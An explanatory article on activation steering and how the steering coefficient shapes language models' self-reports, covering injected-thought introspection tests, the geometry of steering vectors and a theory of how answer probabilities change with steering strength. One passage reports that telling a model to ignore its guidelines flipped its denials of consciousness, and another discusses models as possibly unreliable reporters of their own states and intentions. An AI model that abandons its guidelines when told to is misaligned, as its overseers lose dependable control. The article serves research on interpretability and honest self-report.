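# Steering strength, coherence and confabulation in language models' reports about themselves

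## Steering a model while asking it about itself

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it or altering the prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the numbers it computes internally. Researchers have used the technique to make models more or less sycophantic, more or less likely to refuse requests, or prone to talking constantly about weddings. More recently, they have steered models while asking them questions about themselves, such as whether they notice anything odd in their processing or have experiences. The answers depend heavily on the steering strength, and it is hard to tell when they are evidence about the model.

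### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs, and the input to each run includes everything the model has written so far.

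The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this list and the lists for earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a small model used in early steering work, the list has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

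Since every layer works by adding to the same running total, an outsider can add to it as well. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient, or steering strength. Suppose the list had only two entries, with h = (1.0, 0.5) and v = (0.2, −0.4). With α = 2 the new activation is (1.4, −0.3), and all later layers compute from that instead. A negative α pushes the other way. The model's weights stay as they were, so the effect vanishes once the researcher stops adding the vector. Besides α, the researcher has to choose a layer (usually somewhere in the middle or a little later) and the tokens at which to add the vector.

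The usual explanation for why steering should have a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. If there is a direction for politeness, then moving the activations along it should make the text more polite. This remains a hypothesis, and steering experiments are a good part of the evidence for it.

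### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to steer a model uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a sentence that began "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model produced a declaration of love.

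One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead (many later papers cite this work as Rimsky et al., 2024). One of their questions tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents to the change, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The first prompt set holds questions like this one, each ending in the letter for the behavior of interest, here consent. The second set holds the same questions ending in the other letter. The researchers recorded the activation at the letter in every prompt and took the average difference:

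v = average of [ a(question, consenting letter) − a(question, refusing letter) ]

Everything the two sets share, such as the topic and the wording, should cancel out, but any other difference between them stays in the vector. This is a limitation because nobody can inspect a steering vector and list what it contains. A vector labeled "consent" might also make the model more agreeable in general, or more likely to say "yes".

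Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, or latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active, give it a label such as "deception", and add a scaled copy of its direction to the model's activations during generation. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, did this with latents for deception and role-play while asking Llama 3.3 70B about its experience. With this method, the researcher doesn't choose the contrast in advance, but the label is still an interpretation.

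### Why anyone would steer during an interview

Researchers steer a model while asking it about itself mainly because they distrust its ordinary answer. Developers build a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers choose a much smaller collection of example dialogues and train the model further on these and on judgments about which of two answers is better. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in each kind of data. It was absent from the Pile, a pretraining corpus of some 383 billion tokens, and occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer corpus, Dolma. In the example dialogues for the open model OLMo 2, it occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

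The trained answer is also easy to change. Šekrst asked a small, finished version of OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, and it denied this 23 times out of 25. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times out of 25. Formatting also affects how models answer. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested the same weights of eight chat models with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. With the template, 53% of answers to questions about the model contained a disclaimer of the "I'm just an AI" kind, and 1% used the language of feeling. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%.

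Models' ordinary self-reports seem to be products of training and format, and some researchers think they hide something. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) argues that a model trained to deny preferences it visibly has becomes an unreliable reporter in general, including on its intentions and its safety. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) proposes more narrowly that the refusal habits models acquire in post-training teach them to deny having thoughts or internal states, which suppresses reports they could otherwise make. If so, steering the activations might weaken the habit. Turner and colleagues had already described a general version of this idea as "elicitation overhang", meaning abilities that a model has but that no one has found the right prompt to bring out.

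All of this assumes that the model internally holds a different answer from the one it gives. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested this for sentience in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They asked models from three families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, over a hundred questions about consciousness and inner experience, then applied classifiers meant to detect what a model internally treats as true. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Such classifiers can miss things, and sentience is only one topic, but the result means we can't start by assuming that steering reveals a suppressed answer.

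A worse problem is that the vector may produce the answer directly. Lindsey (2026) gives an example in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model is asked what it is thinking about while being steered toward the word "love". It may well begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and then add "love". The answer is correct in a way, but the model could have given it without first registering its own state.

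Šekrst makes the same point about an experiment in which other researchers added a direction for "claimed consciousness". They built the direction by subtracting activations for answers that deny consciousness from activations for answers that affirm it, so it encodes a tendency to give affirming answers. When the model then affirms consciousness, the result shows that its report depends on that tendency, but not whether the report depends on the state it describes.

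I find it useful to look at Maczan's experiments with this in mind, because there the steering runs in both directions.

 

Maczan computed a disclaimer direction (the average activation when a model is disclaiming, minus the average when it isn't) and could raise the rate of disclaimers by adding it or lower the rate by subtracting it. In Gemma 2 9B without its chat template, adding the direction raised the rate from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. Adding and subtracting use the same arithmetic, and the procedure doesn't show which one produces the honest answer, even if the answer after subtraction can be called less guarded.

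### The injected-thought test

Researchers can check a model's self-report by asking about a state whose content they already know. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced concept injection for this purpose in 2025. The researcher adds a known concept to the model's activations and compares the model's answer with it.

Lindsey first made a concept vector for each of 50 words, among them dust, trumpets, secrecy and bread. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer. He then subtracted the average activation over 100 other words put into the same prompt.

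Lindsey then told the model, in the prompt, that he was an interpretability researcher who could inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. He explained that half of the trials would contain an injected thought about a specific word and that the other half were controls. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials he added the vector at every token from just before the question until the end of the answer, and on control trials he added nothing. He repeated this at different layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination.

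Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question because of the "love" problem. Steering a model toward the word "bread" can easily make it say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought". An answer counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from how often bread came up in its own output. Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether snakes have eyelids, to check that the vectors don't just make the model answer "yes" to everything.

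A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, goals, experience or processing. Detection means that the model reports that something was injected, and identification means that it names the injected concept correctly. A model can do one without the other, so Macar and colleagues also measure identification separately, by starting the model's answer with "yes" and letting it fill in the concept. They give credit for detection only when the model says "yes" more often on injection trials than on control trials, because a model that always said "yes" would be right on every injection trial.

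Coherence is the degree to which an answer is fluent, consistent and responsive to the question. A coherent answer can still be false. Confabulation is a fluent self-report, given without intent to deceive, that is false or was not caused by the state it describes. A true self-report can therefore be a confabulation. In Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report, a model describes itself as a transformer-based language model because training taught it those words, not because it inspected its own architecture.

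The test still has a gap, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. On every injection trial, someone has altered the activations and the model is in an unusual state, while on control trials neither is true. A correct "yes" could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual, including an unusual prompt, without any monitoring of internal states as such.

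### Little change, changed answers, collapse

Each of these experiments needs a value for the steering strength, α. People who work with steering tend to report that low strengths change little, higher ones change the content of the answers, and still higher ones make the text incoherent. Maczan's figures for the disclaimer direction are a useful first example. They pool three chat models' answers to questions about themselves, with the chat template on. Without steering, 54% of the answers contained a disclaimer.

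| α | Disclaimers when adding the direction | Disclaimers when subtracting it | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The pattern appears here, but four values of α are too few to show where one regime turns into the next, and a coefficient of 2 in this experiment need not mean the same as a coefficient of 2 in another. In the bottom row, the disclaimers are gone at α = 6, but all of the text is broken, so their absence is not evidence that the model has become more candid. The 5% at α = 3 is harder to interpret, because disclaimers have nearly vanished while most of the text is still intact. Maczan used α = 2 for the main experiments because it had a strong effect and kept broken text below 1%. Those criteria are sensible if the aim is to change the disclaimer rate, but they don't test whether the model's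 reports are true.

Maczan also ran a control at α = 2 with a random vector of the same length as the disclaimer direction. It made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but it cut the disclaimer rate in Qwen by 25 percentage points, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation. So a vector with no intended meaning can change how a model describes itself, even at a strength where the text is still fluent.

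## What the steering coefficient measures

The steering coefficient α multiplies the steering vector, so how far steering moves an activation depends on both α and the vector's length. How much that movement matters depends on the length of the activation. Length here means the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

Researchers follow different conventions for the steering vector's length. Some, including Taimeskhanov and colleagues, use the raw vector that the subtraction produces. Others divide it by its norm to get a unit vector, which has length 1. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting the Disturbance*, which tested whether Llama 3.1 8B notices injected concepts. With a unit vector, α is the length of the push, but with a raw vector the length is α times the vector's norm, so readers can't calculate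 it unless the researchers report that norm.

Raw vectors also differ in length between concepts, so the same coefficient can change the model's activations by different amounts within a single experiment. Lindsey found that the strength at which Claude recognized an injection varied with the concept, and unequal vector lengths may partly explain this.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has norm 100 and a raw steering vector has norm 8. Suppose also that the two are perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly are. With α = 4, the push has length 32. The old activation and the push form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new activation is the long side:

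turn = arctan(α‖v‖ / ‖h‖) = arctan(32 / 100) ≈ 18°

new length = √(100² + 32²) ≈ 105

The same arithmetic gives very different results for other choices:

| Vector | α | Length of push | Turn | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, norm 8 | 4 | 32 | 18° | 105 |
| Raw, norm 8 | 20 | 160 | 58° | 189 |
| Unit length | 4 | 4 | 2° | 100 |

A coefficient of 4 turns the activation by 18 degrees under one convention and by 2 degrees under the other, which uses the unit vector. With the unit vector, α would have to be 32 to match the first row. The angle also grows more slowly than the coefficient. From the first row to the second, α rises fivefold and the angle only about threefold. If the activation is perpendicular to the steering vector, no coefficient can turn it by more than 90 degrees.

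Real activations aren't all perpendicular to the vector. An activation that already points partly along the vector turns less than a perpendicular one would, and one that points away from it can turn further. A single α therefore turns activations by different angles across the tokens of one answer.

### The length of the residual stream

The norm of 100 was invented, and real norms vary widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average norms of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model, each at the layer where the researchers steered. Their steering vectors had unit length, so they had to scale their coefficients to match these norms, up to 1,000 in Qwen, 400 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. A perpendicular push of length 10 turns an activation of norm 35 by 16 degrees, but one of norm 1,577 by only about a third of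 a degree.

Norms also vary between layers of the same model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a norm of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24.

Activation lengths can even change between the question and the answer. The Qwen average of 1,577 in *Steering grids* is for prompt tokens, and the average for tokens the model wrote was about 840. A push of length 1,000 should make an activation of average prompt length 18% longer, but the researchers measured an increase of 57%. In an interview, a fixed coefficient may therefore steer the answer considerably harder than the question.

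### Layers and tokens

The effective strength of steering also depends on which layers and tokens are steered. Most studies steer one layer at a time, but *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post by vgel about a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steers every layer from 21 to 42. The 22 additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the single-layer equivalent of a strength of 20 applied this way can't be determined from the coefficient alone.

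Equal coefficients can also make comparisons between layers misleading. Hahami and colleagues used the same coefficients on unit vectors at every layer they tested, and found that Llama could tell where or how strongly they had injected a concept only when they injected it in the early layers. They attribute this to how attention passes the signal on. But the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so the same coefficient makes a larger relative change in early layers, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of relative steering strength.

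The choice of tokens matters just as much. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) mostly steered the same tokens as Lindsey, in two very large open models. In one experiment, though, they stopped steering at the last token of the question, and the model named the injected concept far less often. Continued steering alone can therefore produce part of what looks like identification, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

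vgel also removed the vector before the model answered. Steering can still affect the answer in that case, because the model's stored results for the earlier tokens carry the change. With the vector for "cat" at strength 20, the probability of "yes" to the detection question rose from 0.15% to 0.52%. When vgel padded the steered message with meaningless filler text, the same vector at the same strength raised it from 0.02% to 4.2%. The coefficient hadn't changed, but the model had many more steered tokens to draw on.

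### Multiples of a latent's maximum

For a latent from a sparse autoencoder, researchers often state the steering strength relative to the latent's own range. A latent's activation on a given token is the amount of its unit-length direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the model's activation. In a well-known early example, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found the largest activation a latent reached over a large sample of text, then clamped the latent, meaning they held it at a multiple of that value while the model wrote. When they clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

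Clamping a latent adds only the amount needed to reach the target value, so it steers a token less when the latent is already active there, whereas plain addition steers every token equally.

A multiple of a latent's maximum activation shows how far the researcher has taken the latent outside its natural range, but it doesn't determine how far the model's activation vector turns. Templeton and colleagues rescaled these vectors so that their average squared norm equaled their number of entries. A vector with 4,096 entries would therefore typically have a norm of 64. If a latent is inactive on a token, its direction is perpendicular to such a vector there, and its maximum is 5, clamping it at ten times that maximum turns the vector by 38 degrees. With a maximum of 1, the same multiple turns it by 9 degrees.

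The multiple also makes the label seem more reliable than it is. The critical commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the latent stands for the bridge at very high activation levels, but points out that the median text on which the latent is active was irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated rating.

*the eiffel tower llama*, a later attempt to get a similar effect by steering a Llama model with a latent for the Eiffel Tower, measured strength relative to the residual stream instead. The best strength was about half the typical activation norm at the steered layer. Adding a steering vector of that size turns the activation by about 27 degrees if the two are perpendicular. The range of acceptable strengths was narrow, and no single coefficient worked well across prompts.

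### Angle and length

The angle matters because of normalization. In open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each layer rescales its input to a standard length before computing anything from it, so the rescaled input depends on the activation's direction but not its length. The model rescales its final activation in the same way before converting it into probabilities.

Length still has an effect because each layer adds its result to the unscaled running total, and the longer that total is, the less a given addition can turn it. A perpendicular addition of length 10 turns an activation of length 100 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 189 (the α = 20 case above) by only about 3. A large coefficient therefore turns the activation and also reduces how far later layers can turn it.

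Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects experimentally. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. They first trained simple classifiers to recognize each concept from a model's activations. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did barely better than chance. For these concepts, at least, the information is almost entirely in the direction.

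They then steered by angle, setting the cosine of the angle between each token's activation and the steering direction to a chosen value γ, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means fully aligned. In the worked example above, reaching γ = 0.7 would take a coefficient of about 12. At this angle, they compared activations restored to their original length with activations 20% longer. The extra length lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered behavior stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all lengths they tried.

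The angle largely determined how much of the concept appeared, and the length affected how well the model kept working. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room in the activation for everything else the model has to represent. There is some reason to doubt this, because stretching the whole activation doesn't change the concept's share of it, and the next layer removes the stretch before computing anything. The stretch does change how large the later layers' additions are relative to the total, so the benefit must come from that.

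Preserving an activation's length does not guarantee stability either. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered with a fixed coefficient and then shrank each activation back to its original length, the results barely changed. Another length-preserving method, which rotated every activation by a fixed angle, gave much worse perplexity at high strengths. They conclude that researchers should set angle and length separately, because a single additive coefficient changes both by amounts that vary from token to token. They tested only one layer per model, and none of their tasks involved questions to a model about itself.

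### The same number in different studies

The main experiments on steered self-reports combine these conventions in almost every possible way:

| Study and model | Vector | Strengths | Layers | Steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Difference from the average over other words | 1 to 8; best at 2 and 4 | One at a time; best about two-thirds through | From just before the question to the end of the answer |
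| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | Difference from neutral prompts | 3.5 to 6 | One at a time, 20 to 90 | As in Lindsey, except in one experiment |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Difference from neutral prompts | 3 to 11; kept 7 to 10 | One at a time, 20 to 90 | As in Lindsey |
| vgel, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | Main axis of variation between paired prompts | 20; weak version 5 | 21 to 42 together | First message and a preset reply, not the answer |
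| Hahami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Difference scaled to unit length | 1 to 5, 2 to 8 or 2 to 20, depending on the task | One at a time, 0 to 30 | Only the chosen sentences in the prompt |

A strength of 4 falls within the range of four of these five rows. For Lindsey it means four times the length of a concept vector in Claude, and for Hahami and colleagues it means four units of length in a much smaller model, on a handful of tokens. We can't tell which is stronger without knowing the norms involved. Similarly, vgel's strength of 20 doesn't imply steering five times as hard as Lindsey did at 4.

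Steering coefficients can't be compared directly between models, even within one study. Lederman and Mahowald used the same method for both of their models but got higher coefficients for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's vectors may be shorter relative to its activations, so the higher coefficients don't show that it is less sensitive to steering. They also chose the Llama range partly by its results, keeping the strengths at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and the detection rate peaked at 25% or more.

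### Ways to make doses comparable

One remedy is to measure the coefficient in units of the contrast that produced the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study that steered a model toward fear while it judged hazards in images, defines one unit as the average difference between the model's activations for threatening scenes and for neutral ones. These differences had norms of 33 to 59, while the activations had norms of roughly 244 to 391. Adding one unit therefore rotates the activation by about 8 degrees if the two are perpendicular. A unit equal to the activation's full norm would have been about seven times larger, and the researchers expected garbled text at that strength. Contrast units have a natural meaning, but their size depends on the prompts because a sharper contrast gives a longer vector.

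Stating the push as a fraction of the activation's norm is more portable. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does this with unit vectors and the typical norm at each layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's norm, which also corrects for the difference between question and answer. Researchers who keep raw coefficients can report the fraction next to them, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does. For a perpendicular vector, the fraction is the tangent of the angle by which the activation turns, so a fraction of 0.32 turns it about 18 degrees in any model.

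Researchers can also set the angle directly, as Aparin and Gaintseva did. An earlier method, Angular Steering, rotates each activation's component in a chosen plane to a fixed angle without changing the component's length. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested this method against sycophancy and found an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points. It attributes the small gain to the rotation giving every activation the same angle regardless of the input, which erases distinctions the model needs. Other researchers ignore geometry and calibrate each latent until judges give the answers a target score.

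Pushes that are the same fraction of the activation norm can have different effects. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* says its fraction means the same thing at every layer and in every model, but this is true only geometrically. *Look Before You Steer* multiplied its coefficients by the norm at each layer, and coherence collapsed at layer 24. The paper attributes the collapse to the size of the push, which was about 2.5 times larger there than at layer 22. But the push was the same size relative to the activations at both layers, so the more likely cause is that layer 24 is very close to the output.

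The direction of the vector matters too. Lindsey gave random vectors the length of a concept vector at strength 8, and Claude noticed the injection in 9 of 100 trials. With real concept vectors at strength 2, a quarter of that length, it succeeded in about 20% of trials. A random vector of the same length as the concept vector, like the one Maczan used, is a useful control because a difference in results can then be attributed to direction.

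## How answer probabilities change as the coefficient grows

Steering changes a model's answer by changing the probability of each possible next token. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) reported that the probability of a concept appearing in the text followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength grew, and that very strong steering produced gibberish. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) later worked out mathematically why such curves arise. Most of their proofs concern a model much simpler than a real transformer, so they also tested their predictions on eleven transformers.

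### The simplified model

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. Lowercase letters might be one concept and uppercase letters another. The context, or text so far, contains tokens from a single concept. A given next token then has only two possible probabilities, a higher one if it belongs to the same concept as the context and a lower one if it doesn't. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

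Training gives each context its own activation, and a single matrix turns that activation into one score per token. The model then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. It has no attention and no stack of layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. They acknowledge that their picture of concepts is unrealistic, since real texts mix concepts, and abstract concepts such as honesty rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens.

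They build the steering vector as a difference of averages, using equal numbers of contexts from the target concept and from elsewhere. Because the step from activation to scores is linear, adding α times this vector adds α times a fixed amount to each token's score. For a token z, that amount is

M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over the target contexts − average of log p(z | context) over the comparison contexts

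They call M(z) the token's log-odds. If a token has probability 0.2 after every target context and 0.02 after every comparison context, its M is log(0.2 / 0.02), or about 2.3. The steered probability is then

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / sum over all tokens z′ of p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

Steering multiplies each token's original probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. M depends only on the contexts used to build the vector, not on the question the model is answering.

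### A three-token example

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it detects an injected thought while steering it toward "bread", and suppose only three first tokens are possible. "No", "yes" and "bread" start at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and their M values are 0, 1 and 2. At α = 2, the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, which give products of 0.90, 0.59 and 1.09. Dividing by their sum, 2.58, gives the third row of this table:

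| α | "No" | "Yes" | "Bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The probability of "yes" almost triples to a peak near α = 1.9, then falls. At α = 2, a researcher would find "yes" in 23% of steered trials and 8% of control trials. This difference could be mistaken for detection, although nothing in the calculation examines the model's state. The rest of the answer builds on the first token, so a "yes" produced this way can lead to a fluent account of having noticed something.

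The example assumes that the "bread" vector favors "yes" over "no", but it may not. Only the differences between M values matter, because adding the same number to all of them cancels out in the rescaling. In the simplified model, tokens of the target concept always have a positive M, while any other token has an M of zero or below. How far below zero depends partly on how many comparison contexts came from that token's own concept. A vector can therefore favor "yes" over "no" just because "no" was better represented among the comparison contexts. Lindsey's prompts only asked the model to tell him about a word, so there is no obvious reason for the vector to favor either answer, and researchers have to measure any yes-bias directly.

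The effect of steering depends on the starting probabilities as well as the vector. If "no" started at 0.60 and "yes" at 0.38, the same vector at α = 2 would put "yes" at 0.62 instead of 0.23. The observed answer also depends on how the program picks tokens. In the table, "yes" is never the most likely token, so a program that always picked the most likely one would switch from "no" directly to "bread", and its output would not show the rise in "yes".

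### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token in the simplified model behaves like "yes", with a probability that rises to a single peak and then falls. The slope of a token's probability is

p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore gains as long as its M is above the average. Steering keeps moving probability toward tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising and eventually overtakes almost every token. In the example it starts at 0.12 and reaches 1, the M of "yes", at the coefficient where "yes" peaks.

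The tokens with the highest M are an exception. Their probability rises throughout, because the average never exceeds their M. The probability of the tokens with the lowest M falls throughout. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a smaller coefficient than tokens inside it. Some of them peak at a negative coefficient, so any positive steering makes them less likely.

The position of the peak also depends on the context, which is a reason to expect that no single coefficient will suit every question. A peak can occur only when there are at least three possible answers. With only "yes" and "no", the probability of the answer with the higher M can only rise as the coefficient grows, so the other's can only fall.

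### The S-shaped curve of the target concept

Individual target tokens may peak and fall, but the target concept's total probability always rises with α. In the example, "bread" is the whole target concept, and it goes from 0.02 through 0.12, 0.42 and 0.76 to 0.92. If F is the concept's total probability, its slope is

F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The product F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1 and largest in between, so the curve rises slowly at first, steepens and then levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write it using tanh, a standard S-shaped function. This form alone doesn't guarantee a clean S, because any probability can be written that way if the input to tanh can vary with α in any way. Two firmer results are that F always rises with α, and that the logarithm of its odds, F / (1 − F), rises by at most the gap between the highest and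 lowest M per unit of α.

The probability of a concept whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M goes to zero as the coefficient grows. The paper's text describes this probability as returning to its unsteered value, which contradicts the formula and the proof. Garreau, one of the paper's three authors, correctly describes the curve as a bump in slides for a talk on the same work.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also derived an S-shaped curve, but from a different starting point. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and assume that steering shifts the log-odds of this belief in proportion to α. To test this, they asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say. For half of the statements, the answer that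 fit the persona was "no", so a general drift toward "yes" could not have produced the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the curve on some steering strengths and used it to predict the answer probabilities at others. These predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Bigelow and colleagues also added up to 128 example answers in the persona's voice to the prompt. The examples and the steering had additive effects on the log-odds, so a model that had seen more examples needed less steering to change its answer. This weakens the case that steering discloses what a model really holds about itself, since showing it enough answers written in character has the same effect. However, the researchers confined their main analysis to strengths at which the response kept rising, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

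### What steering costs in prediction

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, and the perplexity that Aparin and Gaintseva measured is its exponential. For small coefficients, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises it by approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged across contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small push in either direction makes it worse.

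If the starting probabilities in the three-token example are also the true frequencies, Var(M) is about 0.146. At α = 0.25, the formula gives an increase of 0.0046, close to the exact value of 0.0051. At α = 2, it gives 0.29, while the exact value is 0.71. The square law is therefore accurate only near α = 0.

Near zero, the answer probabilities change in proportion to α. Halving a small coefficient halves this change but cuts the damage to the model's predictions to a quarter, which helps explain why steering can change what a model says while its text stays fluent. The proof assumes that the model's predictions match its training data exactly. A real model's predictions don't, so the damage can also include a term proportional to α, and a small amount of steering in the right direction could even improve the predictions slightly.

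### Very large coefficients

The simplified model leaves out normalization, which changes what happens when α is very large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore analyzed this case for a real transformer architecture. They write the steered scores for the next token as

scores = LN(h + αv + R(α)) · Wᵀ

where h is the activation at the steered layer, R(α) is everything that the later layers add, LN is the final normalization and W is the matrix that turns the result into scores. Because every later layer normalizes its input, R(α) stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes. Meanwhile αv grows without limit and eventually dwarfs the other two terms. The final normalization then removes its length, and only the direction of v is left.

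In the earlier worked example, the activation has norm 100 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it with norm 8, so a coefficient of 100 adds a vector of length 800. If we ignore the later layers, the new activation points 83 degrees away from the old one and only 7 degrees away from the steering vector.

In the limit of a large coefficient, the scores don't depend on the prompt. A question about injected thoughts and a question about the capital of France would produce the same next-token probabilities, so whatever the model writes can't be a response to either question. The same few tokens also stay likely at every step, so the model tends to repeat itself.

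Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that, at α = 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter" for the concept "joy", and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for "math". For "lying", they included "thieves" but also "truth". So even when the vector dominates the output, the most likely words match its label only loosely.

The proof doesn't show how large α has to be before the prompt stops mattering in practice. It also assumes that the researcher steers every input token. When vgel removed the vector before the model answered, the answer tokens had no αv term of their own, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

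### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them toward 12 concepts, including traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as math and medicine. For each concept, they had a larger Gemma model write 500 first-person texts as if it were the concept. In the main experiments, the comparison texts were 500 samples that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt.

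A "depression" vector made this way comes from first-person descriptions of being depressed, so if a steered model reports despair when someone asks how it feels, the vector is enough to explain the answer.

To check how the probabilities of individual tokens rise and fall, the researchers tracked the eight most probable tokens at α = 200. Most rose to a peak and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. In early layers the curves had similar shapes, but the tokens often had little to do with the concept. Because the tokens were chosen by their probability at α = 200, the plots are less informative about tokens like "yes" in the example, which would peak early and have low probability by that point.

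To test the predicted S-shaped curve, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and a judge model classified each completion by whether it expressed the concept. They describe the prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and a difficult concept such as lying gave a messier curve than joy. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept.

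Other deviations came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions with examples removed most of this early rise. The original instructions also told the judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense, so gibberish can score high on the S-shaped curve.

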